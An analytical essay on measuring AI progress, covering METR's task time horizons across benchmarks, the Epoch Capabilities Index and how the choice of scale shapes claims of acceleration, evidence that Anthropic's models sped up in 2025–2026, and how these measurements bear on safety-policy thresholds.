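When growth is counted in doublings, a low start gives no automatic advantage. A horizon that grows from 1 minute to 8 minutes has doubled three times, and so has one that grows from 1 hour to 8 hours. Neither horizon has a ceiling, because testers can always write longer tasks.

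### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

In July 2025 METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks to find out whether other domains were growing like software. The main results were:

| Domain | Tests | 50% horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and software | GPQA, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench and METR's own tasks | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
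| Computer use | OSWorld and WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Data on Tesla's FSD system | Separate method | 0.6 doublings a year |
| Video understanding | Video-MME and CG-Bench | No valid horizon | None estimated |

A horizon that doubles every 2 to 6 months grows by a factor of 4 to 64 in a year. The self-driving horizon doubled about every 20 months, which is a factor of about 1.5 a year. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

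Computer use started far behind, but its time horizon did not grow faster. METR describes it as about two years behind the reasoning and software domains. This fits the other figures, because a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at four months each. Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, was in the group with the longest horizons but had one of the fastest doubling times, at about three months.

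This is useful but limited evidence against the idea that weak domains naturally grow faster. METR had few domains with short horizons, so it couldn't say whether such domains would catch up or stagnate. A single weakness may also hold back a whole domain. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, and fixing such a problem could produce a sudden rise.

The benchmarks may also be biased towards fast growth. People tend to build tests for skills they expect AI to acquire soon, and tests that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. Self-driving was the only domain METR measured outside a benchmark, and it showed the slowest growth. One case isn't enough to show that real-world performance grows slowly everywhere, but the comparison doesn't rule that out.

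The UK AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete doubles every 8 months, and later put the doubling time at 4.7 months. These estimates correspond to yearly growth by factors of 2.8 and 5.9. The later one is within METR's 2025 range for reasoning and software. Cybersecurity had the largest multiple of the six AI Index tests, but its growth in task length doesn't stand out in the same way.

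### What an assumed slope does to growth

METR had results for individual tasks, or for groups of easy and hard tasks, on only some of the benchmarks. On the others it had one overall score per model, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope. METR therefore assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the observed score.

This assumption has a large effect on growth. Suppose that every task on a test takes people 10 minutes, and that the best score rises from 20% to 80% in a year:

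| Slope | Horizon at start | Horizon at end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24 seconds | 4.1 hours | 1.3 months |
| 0.6 | 2 minutes | 50 minutes | 2.6 months |
| 1.2 | 4.5 minutes | 22 minutes | 5.2 months |

The same two scores give a 5-fold or a 600-fold rise in horizon, depending on the slope. If the assumed slope is half the true one, horizons appear to double in half the time they actually take.

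METR saw this on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test, where it had enough data to estimate the slope. The true slope was much higher than 0.6, and the shortcut method made growth look too fast. The shortcut worked better on METR's own tasks, with horizons usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two.

The problem matters most for computer use. METR still wanted task-by-task results for OSWorld and WebArena, among other data, because the relationship between task length and difficulty on these tests could change the estimated growth rate. If the slope is 0.3, computer use was growing about twice as fast as METR estimated, and it would have had the steeper curve despite its low starting point.

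### Whose hour?

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's contractors come to each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer. For SWE-bench Verified, the times are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. For OSWorld, METR divided the length of demonstrations by 0.7236, because people succeeded only 72.36% of the time. For Mock AIME, METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated how long test-takers should spend on each question in a three-hour exam. He timed himself on problems from MATH.

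These differences make it hard to say that one domain is 40 times ahead of another, but a constant error doesn't distort doubling times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by adding uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

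An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose that METR's times are right for tasks of up to 4 hours but double the true time for 8-hour tasks. A model whose true horizon rises from 4 hours to 8 would then appear to go from 4 to 16, which is two doublings instead of one. Many of the longest tasks have only estimated times, with no successful human attempt to measure. One of the main contributors to METR's original paper credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that this could distort estimates of how much growth sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler identifies a related bias, that stronger professionals may have worked on the harder tasks, but METR's published data can't show whether this happened.

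### Where longer tasks aren't harder

The method fails altogether if length doesn't predict difficulty. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in the two groups are 1 and 45 minutes, the slope is only about 0.14. METR extrapolated that the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That would give the model a horizon of over 16 hours, though nobody thought it could do 16 hours of office work.

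METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't usually require more steps. A question might depend on three moments, whether the video lasts five minutes or fifty. METR tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the relevant parts of each video. The model's success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, and the confidence interval included zero. METR excludes a domain if more than half of the models have slopes below 0.25.

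A person can skip through a video, so its length is a poor substitute for human working time, and a proper timing study might give a better result. But the problem also appears outside video. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no significant relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, although expensive jobs presumably take longer. On GPQA Diamond, the link between task length and success weakened as models approached the top score. In such cases METR recommends reporting the percentage score, which reintroduces the floor and ceiling.

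### Running out of long tasks

Human working time has no upper limit, but a set of tasks limits the horizons that METR can measure, because it needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. Most of the tasks that determined the original estimates took contractors 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

The confidence intervals were already very wide when METR added its 16-hour warning in May 2026. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours with an interval from 5 hours to 66. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, came out two months earlier and had about half the horizon. Even if we knew GPT-5.2's horizon exactly, the true change between the two models could be anything from a slight fall to an 11-fold rise. Errors tend to affect successive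 models in similar ways, so the comparison is somewhat more reliable than this range suggests. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The interval also weakens the case against the logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data. That curve levels off at no more than about seven hours, so a true horizon of five or six hours for Claude Opus 4.6 would still be below its limit.

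Changing the set of tasks can also change the estimates. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes when METR switched to the larger task set in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). If a chart used the old estimate for one model and the new estimate for the next, the growth it showed would come partly from the change in tasks.

In a further update, published in November 2026, METR evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker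 at tasks that needed judgment than at coding.

In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, but the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

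The grades for evaluation design have improved, but they are ordinal. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from "clearly below" and "borderline above", so this kind of judgment can't yet be plotted on the same chart as coding. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Does the chart measure anything that matters?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic, that the people who set the human times were a very small and biased sample, and that horizons are much shorter at 80% success. Many of the facts behind his first objection come from METR's own paper. A program scores every task, none of the tasks involves working with or against other agents, and few penalize mistakes or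 require careful use of a limited resource.

His objections weaken the horizon estimates more than the estimates of their growth. If the people timed were unrepresentative, every horizon may be too long or too short, but ErnestScribbler's results suggest that this hardly affects the doubling time. Witkin accepts that the rate of improvement is similar at 50% and 80% success rates. To address realism, METR's original paper scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as irreversible mistakes and unclear measures of success. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* notes that messiness hindered AI more than people, but that AI improved at a similar rate on messy and neat tasks. So "almost nothing" is too strong if the question is how fast AI is improving at software. Witkin's case is stronger for jobs, because even METR's messiest tasks are tidier than most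 work.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes a similar complaint about the 50% standard and adds that METR's tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95% success. Raising the standard is a sensible way to delay the ceiling, but very high standards need better data. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, and almost none could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

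The 80% horizon is also a weaker check than it seems. METR fits one curve with two parameters to all the results and reads both the 50% and 80% horizons from it, so a change in the slope can raise one horizon and lower the other.

### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) argues that AI's horizons on real work are far shorter, and growing far more slowly, than popular charts suggest. He compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with projections that extend METR's horizons to newer models using their ECI scores, and with projections from *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of very rapid progress.

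At 80% success, the ECI-based estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the frontier on 1 September 2026, the ECI method gave a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which implies horizons on real work of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

The 26.7 hours is a projection, not a METR measurement. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes in December 2025, and to reach 26.7 hours in nine months, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks. Claude Opus 4.5's figure may have been unusually low, but much of the 133-fold gap probably comes from the projection. The gap is therefore better evidence for Naam's case against the projections than for a 133-fold difference between tests and real work.

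According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set, and people disagree about how to interpret the difference. Part of the difference may come from whose working time is measured. An OpenAI researcher who knows the project can finish in one hour what might take METR's contractor several, so OpenAI's horizons would be shorter even for the same work.

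Naam's claim about slow growth is less secure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures allow a rough estimate of the horizons. Treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's curve through both success rates at each date:

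| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 18 months |

On real work at OpenAI, the time horizon at 50% success grew about as fast as it did on METR's benchmarks, but the horizon at 80% success, the standard Naam uses, barely grew. The two rates differ because agents improved more on longer tasks, in log-odds, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length.

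The 80% row is sensitive to small changes in the data, because it extrapolates the curve from tasks of two hours or more down to tasks of about 15 minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time about seven and a half months. Employees may also have given their agents harder tasks as they came to trust them more, which would hide some of the improvement.

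Naam discusses three objections in an addendum: the ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly affect the 80% horizon. If 15% of real tasks were impossible, an agent would have to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this requirement alone would cut its 80% horizon to a fifth. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon, however good it was. Impossible tasks would make the horizon too short at every date, but they would not by themselves explain why it grew slowly.

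Task length is only part of what makes OpenAI's work hard for agents. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. If the monitoring and coding tasks were equally long, the gap between 79% and 25% would equal the effect of making a task 16 times longer, assuming a slope of 0.6.

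## Does the choice of scale decide whether progress is speeding up?

The choice of scale can decide whether progress appears to speed up, if the change in pace is gradual. Stretching the upper part of a scale makes steady progress look like acceleration, and squeezing it makes the same progress look like a slowdown. A sudden change of pace is harder to create or hide by changing the scale, because it appears on every smooth scale. This distinction matters for two recent claims that AI progress has sped up, one about 2024 and one about the year starting in October 2025.

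### How rescaling bends a curve

Let x be a capability on one scale and y = f(x) the same capability on another, where f is a smooth function that always rises as x rises. The better of two systems then has the higher number on both scales, so their order never changes. The chain rule of calculus relates the two speeds:

dy/dt = f′(x) · dx/dt

Here f′(x) is the slope of f, or how much y changes for a small change in x. Differentiating again gives the acceleration:

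d²y/dt² = f′(x) · d²x/dt² + f″(x) · (dx/dt)²

If progress on the first scale is steady, d²x/dt² is zero and only the last term, f″(x)(dx/dt)², remains. Since (dx/dt)² is positive, this term has the same sign as the curvature f″(x). So y speeds up where f is getting steeper and slows down where f is flattening.

| Year | x | y = 2ˣ | y = √x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.41 |
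| 3 | 3 | 8 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2 |

The yearly gains are 1, 1 and 1 on the first scale, 2, 4 and 8 on the second, and 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27 on the third. All three scales rank the years in the same order. If we don't know which scale measures ability in equal steps, we can't say whether ability is accelerating.

Suppose that the speed on the first scale doubles overnight. The level x is the same just before and just after the change, so f′(x) is the same too, and dy/dt also doubles. Every smooth scale therefore shows a break of the same factor at that moment. A false break appears only if the scale's own slope changes abruptly, as it can when two different tests are joined end to end.

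### Why one chart is straight and another exponential

The best AI models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen in something close to a straight line, while METR's time horizons have risen exponentially. The two charts show nearly the same thing, even though the first looks like steady improvement and the second looks like an explosion.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, matched its capability scores to METR's horizons. The researchers fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest:

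time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is capability on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The formula accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

| Capability C | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4 minutes |
| 2.1 | 24 minutes |
| 2.6 | 2.5 hours |
| 3.1 | 16 hours |

Each step of 0.5 multiplies the horizon by about 6.3, so capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the horizon. Epoch AI says that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points on its current scale corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

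The average scores on METR's own tasks follow the same pattern, as data published by Epoch AI show:

| Model | Average score | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36% | 5 minutes |
| o1-preview | 49% | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 56 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 289 minutes |

Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about 5 to 8 points in the average score. This is partly built into METR's equation, which uses the logarithm of the horizon as its measure of ability, although METR publishes the horizon itself.

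The equation doesn't fit every kind of task, as the video tests showed, so the exponential doesn't come from the equation alone. The equation may fit METR's tasks because human working time grows exponentially with difficulty. Psychologists who time people on test questions often find that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, and that abler people are faster by a roughly constant factor. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time people need, the horizon of a machine that climbs one step a year will grow exponentially. The steep curve would then reflect how long hard tasks take people more than how AI improves.

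### Was one new version a bigger advance than all earlier AI?

If every hour of task length counts as an equal unit of ability, then Claude Opus 4.6 added more ability than all earlier work on AI combined, which is an odd conclusion. Its time horizon was about 12 hours, while that of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, was about 5. The gain of about 7 hours is more than the 5 hours between zero and Opus 4.5.

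The usual caveats about time horizons don't remove the problem. If real work is ten times harder than METR's tasks, and every horizon should therefore be a tenth as long, the two gaps become 0.7 and 0.5 hours, and the second version still accounts for the larger gap. When horizons are measured at an 80% success rate, the step is smaller, at about 40% of all earlier progress, which is still a lot for a single version.

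The conclusion also does not depend on one noisy measurement. In Epoch AI's data, the horizon rose by 114 minutes in total up to Claude Opus 4.1, then by another 175 minutes from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5. The increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 25 times the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Growth looks more ordinary when counted in doublings. GPT-2's horizon was about 2 seconds, so there were about 13 doublings between it and Opus 4.5. The step to Opus 4.6 added 1.3 more, about a tenth as many.

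When a quantity more than doubles, it grows by more than its entire previous total. OpenAI's annualized revenue more than doubled in 2025, and people don't find that absurd, because a dollar of revenue is worth the same at any level. The argument against reading time horizons on a linear scale therefore depends on whether an hour of task length is also worth the same at any level.

Hours are probably not the right scale for measuring ability. A child who goes on from multiplication tables to a doctorate in mathematics ends up solving problems that take thousands of times longer, but few people would call the adult thousands of times better at mathematics. Hours make more sense as a measure of economic value, because employers pay for working time. But a machine that completes an eight-hour task half the time can't reliably replace a day of human work, so its value need not double when the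 length of the tasks it completes at that rate doubles.

### What counts as an equal step on the ECI?

The ECI avoids treating hours as ability, but it needs an assumption of its own to define an equal step. For each model and benchmark, it uses this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is the benchmark's *discrimination*, or how sharply its scores rise with capability. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

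If p is the score as a fraction, the same equation in log-odds is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D)

One more unit of capability therefore adds α to the log-odds at any starting level. If α is 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is two.

In the original paper, a program estimated α, C and D together by fitting them to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but they overlap enough to distinguish hard benchmarks from easy ones. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

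A large multiple from a low baseline can be a small step on the ECI. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 nano had an ECI of 139 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, while one version of GPT-5 mini had an ECI of 142 and scored 19%. The second FrontierMath score is 2.4 times the first, but the ECI is only about 3 points higher. The same version of GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of a mathematics competition. A single capability score can fit both of its results because FrontierMath is much harder.

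The zero and the unit of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes GPT-5's score about 15% higher. On the paper's original scale, the two models scored 1.81 and 2.65, which makes GPT-5's score 46% higher. Neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is. At best, only the differences between scores are meaningful, as with temperatures in Celsius.

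Even the gaps depend on the choice of σ. Suppose that the best score on one test is 10%, 50% and 90% in three successive years. Three S-shaped curves give three different accounts of what happened to ability:

| S-shaped curve | Gain from 10% to 50% | Gain from 50% to 90% | Ability seems to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), the logistic curve | 2.2 | 2.2 | grow steadily |
| exp(−e⁻ᶻ), which nears 100% slowly | 1.2 | 1.9 | speed up |
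| 1 − exp(−eᶻ), which leaves 0% slowly | 1.9 | 1.2 | slow down |

We can't determine which curve to use from the scores alone. Having many overlapping tests helps only if every test's curve has the same S-shape apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, we could stretch the top half of the capability scale, redraw each test's curve to compensate, and predict exactly the same scores, so we could be certain only of the order of the models.

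Test-makers have no reason to choose the same mix of easy and hard tasks. If a test includes many tasks of similar difficulty, the score rises sharply when models reach that level.

On a mathematics test of 300 problems, a 20-percentage-point jump means 60 more correct answers. Models may have become much better at mathematics in general, or learned one technique that 60 similar problems require. The score would be the same in both cases, so one would have to read the solutions to tell which had happened.

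Combining many benchmarks averages out some of these irregularities, but not the ones they share. Test-makers all look for tasks that distinguish between current models, and they often favour the same subjects. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend may therefore provide no more evidence than three or four independent ones.

### Epoch AI's defence

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear. It says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It acknowledges that some things people care about, such as the time horizon, aren't linear in ECI points. But it also says that a change in the slope of the ECI indicates faster or slower progress, and the choice of σ puts that claim in doubt.

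Some evidence supports the index. The program that produced the original scores did not use release dates or computing power, but the best models' scores still rose almost linearly, at about 0.55 units a year. The scores also predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. The combined score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 62% for the typical benchmark among the 18 with enough data. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the statistical model's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in benchmark scores on average.

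These results are good evidence that one number can summarise much of what benchmarks measure. They are much weaker evidence that the scale is spaced correctly, since a stretched scale with redrawn curves would predict the benchmark scores equally well. The straight line doesn't show that the spacing is correct either, because nobody knows whether the models' real ability has grown in a straight line.

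Other reasonable S-shaped curves would probably leave the overall picture much the same. Even replacing each model's ECI with its rank among all the models, which discards the size of the gaps between them, gives numbers that have a correlation of about 0.97 with the original scores. But two scales can correlate this closely and still show different amounts of acceleration. Growth in rank, for example, depends on how often companies release models, so a company that split one large upgrade into ten small ones would climb ten places instead of one. Such distortions hardly affect the claim that AI has kept improving, but they matter a great deal for the claim that it is improving 1.9 times as fast as before.

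### Did progress speed up in 2024?

In a study of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI found that the growth rate of the best ECI score had nearly doubled. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record, and the best fit put the breakpoint at 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which Epoch AI reports as a 90% acceleration. On METR's time horizons, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

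The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1. In 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion, two lines fitted the data better than one, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. But Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, and if the change was smooth, rescaling could have produced it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its method for detecting accelerations on simulated data in which progress never accelerated. The method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

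Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the change, but the estimated breakpoint is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model in Epoch AI's data, in September 2024. The 90% interval for the breakpoint also ends before the release, in August. The method may explain part of this gap. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump, so a jump in late 2024 could make the second line steeper and move the breakpoint earlier.

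A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for a jump. It tested eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted results not used to fit it. The data were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning tasks. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate.

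WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch AI points out that it allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where companies can train models more easily because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

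### Could newer tests have produced the 2024 acceleration?

A change in the tests could also explain why the ECI and METR's horizons sped up at about the same time. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. In the ECI's equation, their average discrimination (α) is about 1.5 times that of older benchmarks, so the same gain in ability produces a larger gain in log-odds. Dividing by α corrects for this only if the estimates of α are right.

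The estimates of α may be too low for the newer tests. Because many benchmarks have little data, the program keeps α away from extreme values. Without this restraint, the newer benchmarks come out about twice as discriminating as the older ones. If the true ratio is 2 and the index uses 1.5, the index overstates the speed of progress on newer tests relative to older ones by a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.3. Correcting for this would still leave an acceleration of roughly 1.4-fold, down from 1.9-fold.

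The subjects of the new tests could add to the effect. Reasoning models are especially good at mathematics and programming, so adding more tests in those subjects makes an index favor them. Part of the rise in "general" capability would then reflect a change in what the index measures.

METR's task set also joins two kinds of task. The original set had 170 tasks, including 66 very short ones that need only a single step. The longer tasks need many steps, so any gain in reliability per step has a larger effect on a model's chance of completing them. Scores should therefore rise faster once models have mastered most of the short tasks, even if their underlying ability grows at a constant rate.

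The timing fits, because the short tasks made up 39% of the set and the best average score in Epoch AI's data rose from 40% in November 2023 to 48% in June 2024. This evidence is only suggestive, since models solve some long tasks before they have mastered all the short ones.

The agreement between the two measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the ECI were exactly the logarithm of the horizon in different units, both would have to show the same acceleration, whether the models or the tests caused it. The ECI shows 90% and the horizon shows 40%, but the ECI's wide interval includes both figures.

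WeirdML V2 has lower discrimination and a steady trend, which fits this explanation but also fits Epoch AI's explanation that companies were training for other things. Reasoning models and more discriminating tests arrived together, so we can't use these trends to separate their effects. A better check would be to give models from before and after 2024 the same wide range of tasks, with similar discrimination at every level. Progress on mathematics and programming tests probably sped up in 2024, but it is much less certain how much of that was faster growth in ability.

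### METR's study of Anthropic

The newest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's examination of Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, published on 5 November. METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers said this implies "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

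The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to *Epoch AI*, hugobowne's page of notes on the index, this version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the public and internal data, so scores on this version aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

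METR also concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In addition to the index, METR saw data on training methods and computing power, reviewed internal surveys and documents, and conducted about 15 interviews, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

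In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these estimates little weight, because employees put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

#### Public models and unreleased ones

The case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on models that the public can't use. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026.

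thezvi grants that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump at *Claude Mythos Preview* and no other change in the rate of progress. Mythos was an unusually large step for Anthropic, and *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that the company made about half a year's normal progress in the two months before it.

A single jump and a lasting acceleration can look the same after a year. Suppose that an index has been rising by 10 points a year:

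| | Gain in the first year | Gain in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of 9 points, then the old rate | 19 | 10 |
| A lasting 1.9-fold acceleration | 19 | 19 |

To tell them apart sooner, we need to know whether models released after the jump kept improving at the faster rate. thezvi thinks the unreleased models show that they did, which rules out a single jump. This is the right kind of evidence, but it comes from only a few models, tested largely on private benchmarks.

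Analysts who add unreleased models also need to date every model the same way. If release usually came four months after the end of training, dating the newest models by the end of training and older ones by public release would add a third of a year's progress to the latest year.

#### Could the scale explain it?

Rescaling could explain away a 1.9-fold acceleration only if a point on the index above the October 2025 level represented about half as much ability as a point below it. That would be a large distortion over a short stretch of the scale. The wrong smooth S-shaped curve might produce part of it, but new tests with different discrimination would be a more likely cause, as in 2024.

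The choice of tests could also favour Anthropic's models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that several Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a programming test and worse on a test involving images. An index with many programming tasks would give more weight to improvement in Anthropic's strongest area. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that the index measures easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

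Outsiders can't check how large these effects are. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

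The redactions don't make METR's conclusion wrong. METR saw the evidence, and thezvi reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's own public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports disagreements within METR's team. Some acceleration at Anthropic is well supported, but readers have to take much of the case for its size on trust.

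### Safety thresholds that depend on a past rate

Some safety policies use multiples like these as thresholds. Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold of double the rate of progress expected without AI's help. Whether a company has crossed such a threshold depends on the scale it uses to measure progress and the rate it uses for comparison.

Suppose progress is steady at 15 ECI points a year, and every 5 points doubles the time horizon. On the ECI, the rate is constant, so it never reaches a threshold of twice the past rate. Measured in minutes of task length, the rate doubles every four months, so it would cross that threshold almost at once. On a percentage test near its ceiling, the rate would fall, and even a real acceleration might not reach the threshold.

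The scale also determines how dramatic doubling the rate of progress sounds. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year, becoming 8 times as long. At 1.9 times that rate, it doubles 5.7 times a year, becoming about 52 times as long.

The reference period can matter as much as the scale. By Epoch AI's figures, the best models improved by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterward. A new rate of 20 points a year would be 2.4 times the earlier rate but only 1.3 times the later one, so it would meet a "double the past rate" threshold only if the earlier period were the reference. According to Infobae, METR notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger.

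Anthropic's threshold also compares progress with a rate nobody has observed, the rate without AI. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the old rate was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, the rate would have been 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18. The new rate is about 1.6 times that (1.9/1.18), which is less than double.

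With the same 80% share, the overall acceleration would have to reach about 2.7 to double the rate expected without AI. That is within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the index. The calculation also assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025. If AI was already speeding up research by then, the rate without it would be lower than 1.18, and the company would be closer to the threshold or past it.

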